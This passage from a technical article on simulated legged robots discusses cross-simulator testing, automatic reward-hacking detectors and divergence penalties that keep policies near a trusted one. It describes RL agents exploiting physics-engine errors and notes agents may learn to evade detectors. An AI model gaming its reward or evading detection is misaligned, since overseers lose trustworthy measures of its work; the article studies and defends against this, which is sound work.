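| MuJoCo, soft and rough ground, altered feet | all three policies fell | two of three fell | none fell |
| Real robot on a soft gym mat | every policy fell | some succeeded | every policy succeeded |

The commanded speed in both MuJoCo tests was 0.8 m/s. The policy trained with domain randomisation averaged only 0.42 m/s before the researchers added the springs, so it was a weak baseline for that test. On the laboratory floor, policies from all three methods worked on the real robot with similar accuracy. The gym-mat test therefore gives the clearest evidence on hardware, although it included few policies.

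These tests measure whether a robot can cope with unfamiliar physics. They don't count exploits, and the training design could still reward some. Cha and colleagues apply no extra torque to half of the simulated robots, and say this is necessary for learning a proper gait. A policy that used an exploit to earn 30 without the torques and 0 with them would average 15, beating a policy without exploits that earned 10 in both cases. Checking each policy's score on the disturbed robots separately would make random torques more effective against exploits that need precise timing.

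### Testing in a second simulator

A policy that exploits one engine's contact solver will often fail in an engine that calculates contact differently. The 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues describes notable differences when researchers moved a robot policy between the Vortex and Bullet engines, in either direction. Such differences usually come from the engines' coordinates, numerical solvers, and friction and contact models.

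A second simulator can therefore expose an error that every version of the first one shares, and running it costs much less than breaking a robot. But the two simulators may share errors, for instance if both treat the legs as perfectly rigid, and a failure in the second doesn't prove that the policy exploited an error in the first.

D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) show in *SKooP* how a single setting can confuse a comparison between simulators. They trained a four-legged robot, Cyberdog 2, to stand and move on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, then tested the policy in MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, and they report that this causes failure in MuJoCo. They seem to mean that the robot fails if MuJoCo also uses zero, since the policies were trained with zero inertia and none failed in the reported tests, in which MuJoCo used 0.002 or 0.005 kg m².

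The likely reason is numerical. Suppose a controller slows a joint with a torque of $-d\,\dot q$, which the program calculates once per time step $h$. If the joint has inertia $I$, its speed after one step is

$$\dot q_{n+1} = \Big(1 - \frac{h\,d}{I}\Big)\,\dot q_n .$$

With illustrative values of $h = 0.002$ s, $d = 0.5$ N m s and $I = 0.0004$ kg m², the bracket equals −1.5, so the joint reverses direction at every step and its speed grows by 50% each time. Adding a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg m² changes the bracket to about 0.81, and the joint slows down as it should. A researcher who saw the robot fail in MuJoCo with zero rotor inertia might blame the policy when the cause was an unstable simulation.

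Transfer worked less well for turning than for straight movement. The error in turning speed was about 1.8 to 3.2 times as large in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym, while the error in linear speed was slightly smaller in MuJoCo. Small differences in these results mean little, because two tests with apparently identical settings gave turning errors of 0.17 and 0.23 in Isaac Gym.

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that the two simulators should serve different purposes. They work on Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, and believe that a highly realistic simulator can make learning harder. An untrained policy explores by choosing random joint positions. A heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, so these random positions quickly require more torque than its motors can supply.

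By one estimate, making a robot $c$ times larger in every dimension multiplies the required stiffness by $c^4$ but the available torque by only $c^3$. Doubling the robot's size therefore requires 16 times the stiffness but provides only 8 times the torque, so the same random movement uses twice the fraction of the available torque.

They therefore trained Apollo first in IsaacLab, with no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy to imitate the predicted movement in a carefully checked MuJoCo model, and ran it on the robot. Removing the motor limits makes it easier for the first policy to find impossible movements, but the new policy can't earn much reward for imitating a movement that the realistic model can't perform. Possible but unwanted movements, such as a cartwheel within the motors'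 limits, could pass through both stages.

Morgenstein and colleagues present this as an argument with one case study. They don't include a comparison with training directly in the realistic simulator, so they haven't shown that realism held Apollo back. They also say that heavy randomisation has fallen out of use, whereas Cha and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, call randomisation the most widely adopted way to prepare a policy for a real robot.

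### Detecting reward hacking automatically

All these tests depend on someone noticing that a policy behaves strangely. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six automatic detectors on 15 tasks. Four used MuJoCo bodies: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. The rest were Atari games, grid worlds and tasks built to encourage hacking.

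One detector looks for episodes in which the reward is unusually high compared with a separate measure of the true objective. Another flags unusual sequences of actions. A third, meant for bugs in the environment, flags a score above

$$Q_3 + 3\,(Q_3 - Q_1) ,$$

where a quarter of scores lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$. If most HalfCheetah runs scored between 9,000 and 11,000, and those were the quartiles, the threshold would be 17,000 and a cartwheel worth 50,000 would stand out. But if cartwheels had become so common that the quartiles were 10,000 and 50,000, the threshold would rise to 170,000 and the detector would miss them.

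Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and agreed closely. For the other 13,091, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their own detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this method is circular and use only the expert labels to measure accuracy.

In the expert set, experts judged 21.3 percent of episodes, or about 459, to be hacks. The detectors found 81.7 percent of these hacks, and 78.4 percent of the episodes they flagged were hacks. At these rates, they caught about 375 hacks, missed 84 and raised about 103 false alarms. If only 1 percent of episodes were hacks and the detectors made errors at the same rates, about seven out of eight alarms would be false, so someone would still have to watch the flagged episodes.

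The results for MuJoCo depend on what counts as the true objective. Shihab and colleagues used energy efficiency for these tasks, and the experts found hacking in 16.2 percent of the MuJoCo episodes. Energy efficiency doesn't measure good posture or correct physics, so a simulated cheetah that gained free energy from a contact error could look extremely efficient, while a sprint that obeyed the physics could look wasteful.

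They also report that a combination of countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled scenarios but lowered performance by 9.1 percent. They expect worse trade-offs in practice, partly because agents may learn to avoid the detectors. Penalising flagged episodes during training gives agents an incentive to do this.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking relative to a trusted base policy and proposes penalizing agents for straying from the states that this policy visits. The penalty could discourage hacks that nobody has thought of, because the designer doesn't have to describe them.

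Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that the new policy spends in state $s$, and $\mu_0(s)$ the share for the trusted one. A common measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence,

$$D = \sum_s \frac{\mu_\pi(s)^2}{\mu_0(s)} - 1 ,$$

which is 0 if the two policies spend their time in the same way. The agent then maximises its return minus $\lambda D$.

For example, HalfCheetah's states can be divided into just two groups, upright and upside down. A trusted runner is upside down 0.1 percent of the time, and a cartwheeler 40 percent. $D$ is about 159 for the cartwheeler and about 0.08 for a new upright gait that turns over 1 percent of the time. A $\lambda$ of about 250 would cancel the cartwheeler's extra return of 40,000 but reduce the upright gait's return by only about 20.

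A penalty on unusual actions would be less reliable here, because small changes in torque can gradually turn a run into a flip. The actions may look familiar even when the posture is unusual.

The main example in *Correlated Proxies* is driving rather than legged movement, so these figures illustrate how the penalty could work on HalfCheetah but don't measure how well it works. They also depend on how the designer divides up the states. If the division included speed, a runner that learned to go much faster than the trusted policy would receive a large penalty, even though running fast is the goal of the task.

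The penalty would also be large for an ant inside a maze wall, provided the trusted policy never goes there. A gait that looked normal but gained a little energy from every footstep would be harder to detect, because it could visit almost the same states as the trusted gait. The energy check that would help explain HalfCheetah's cartwheels could reveal the energy gain, as could running the same policy in another physics engine.
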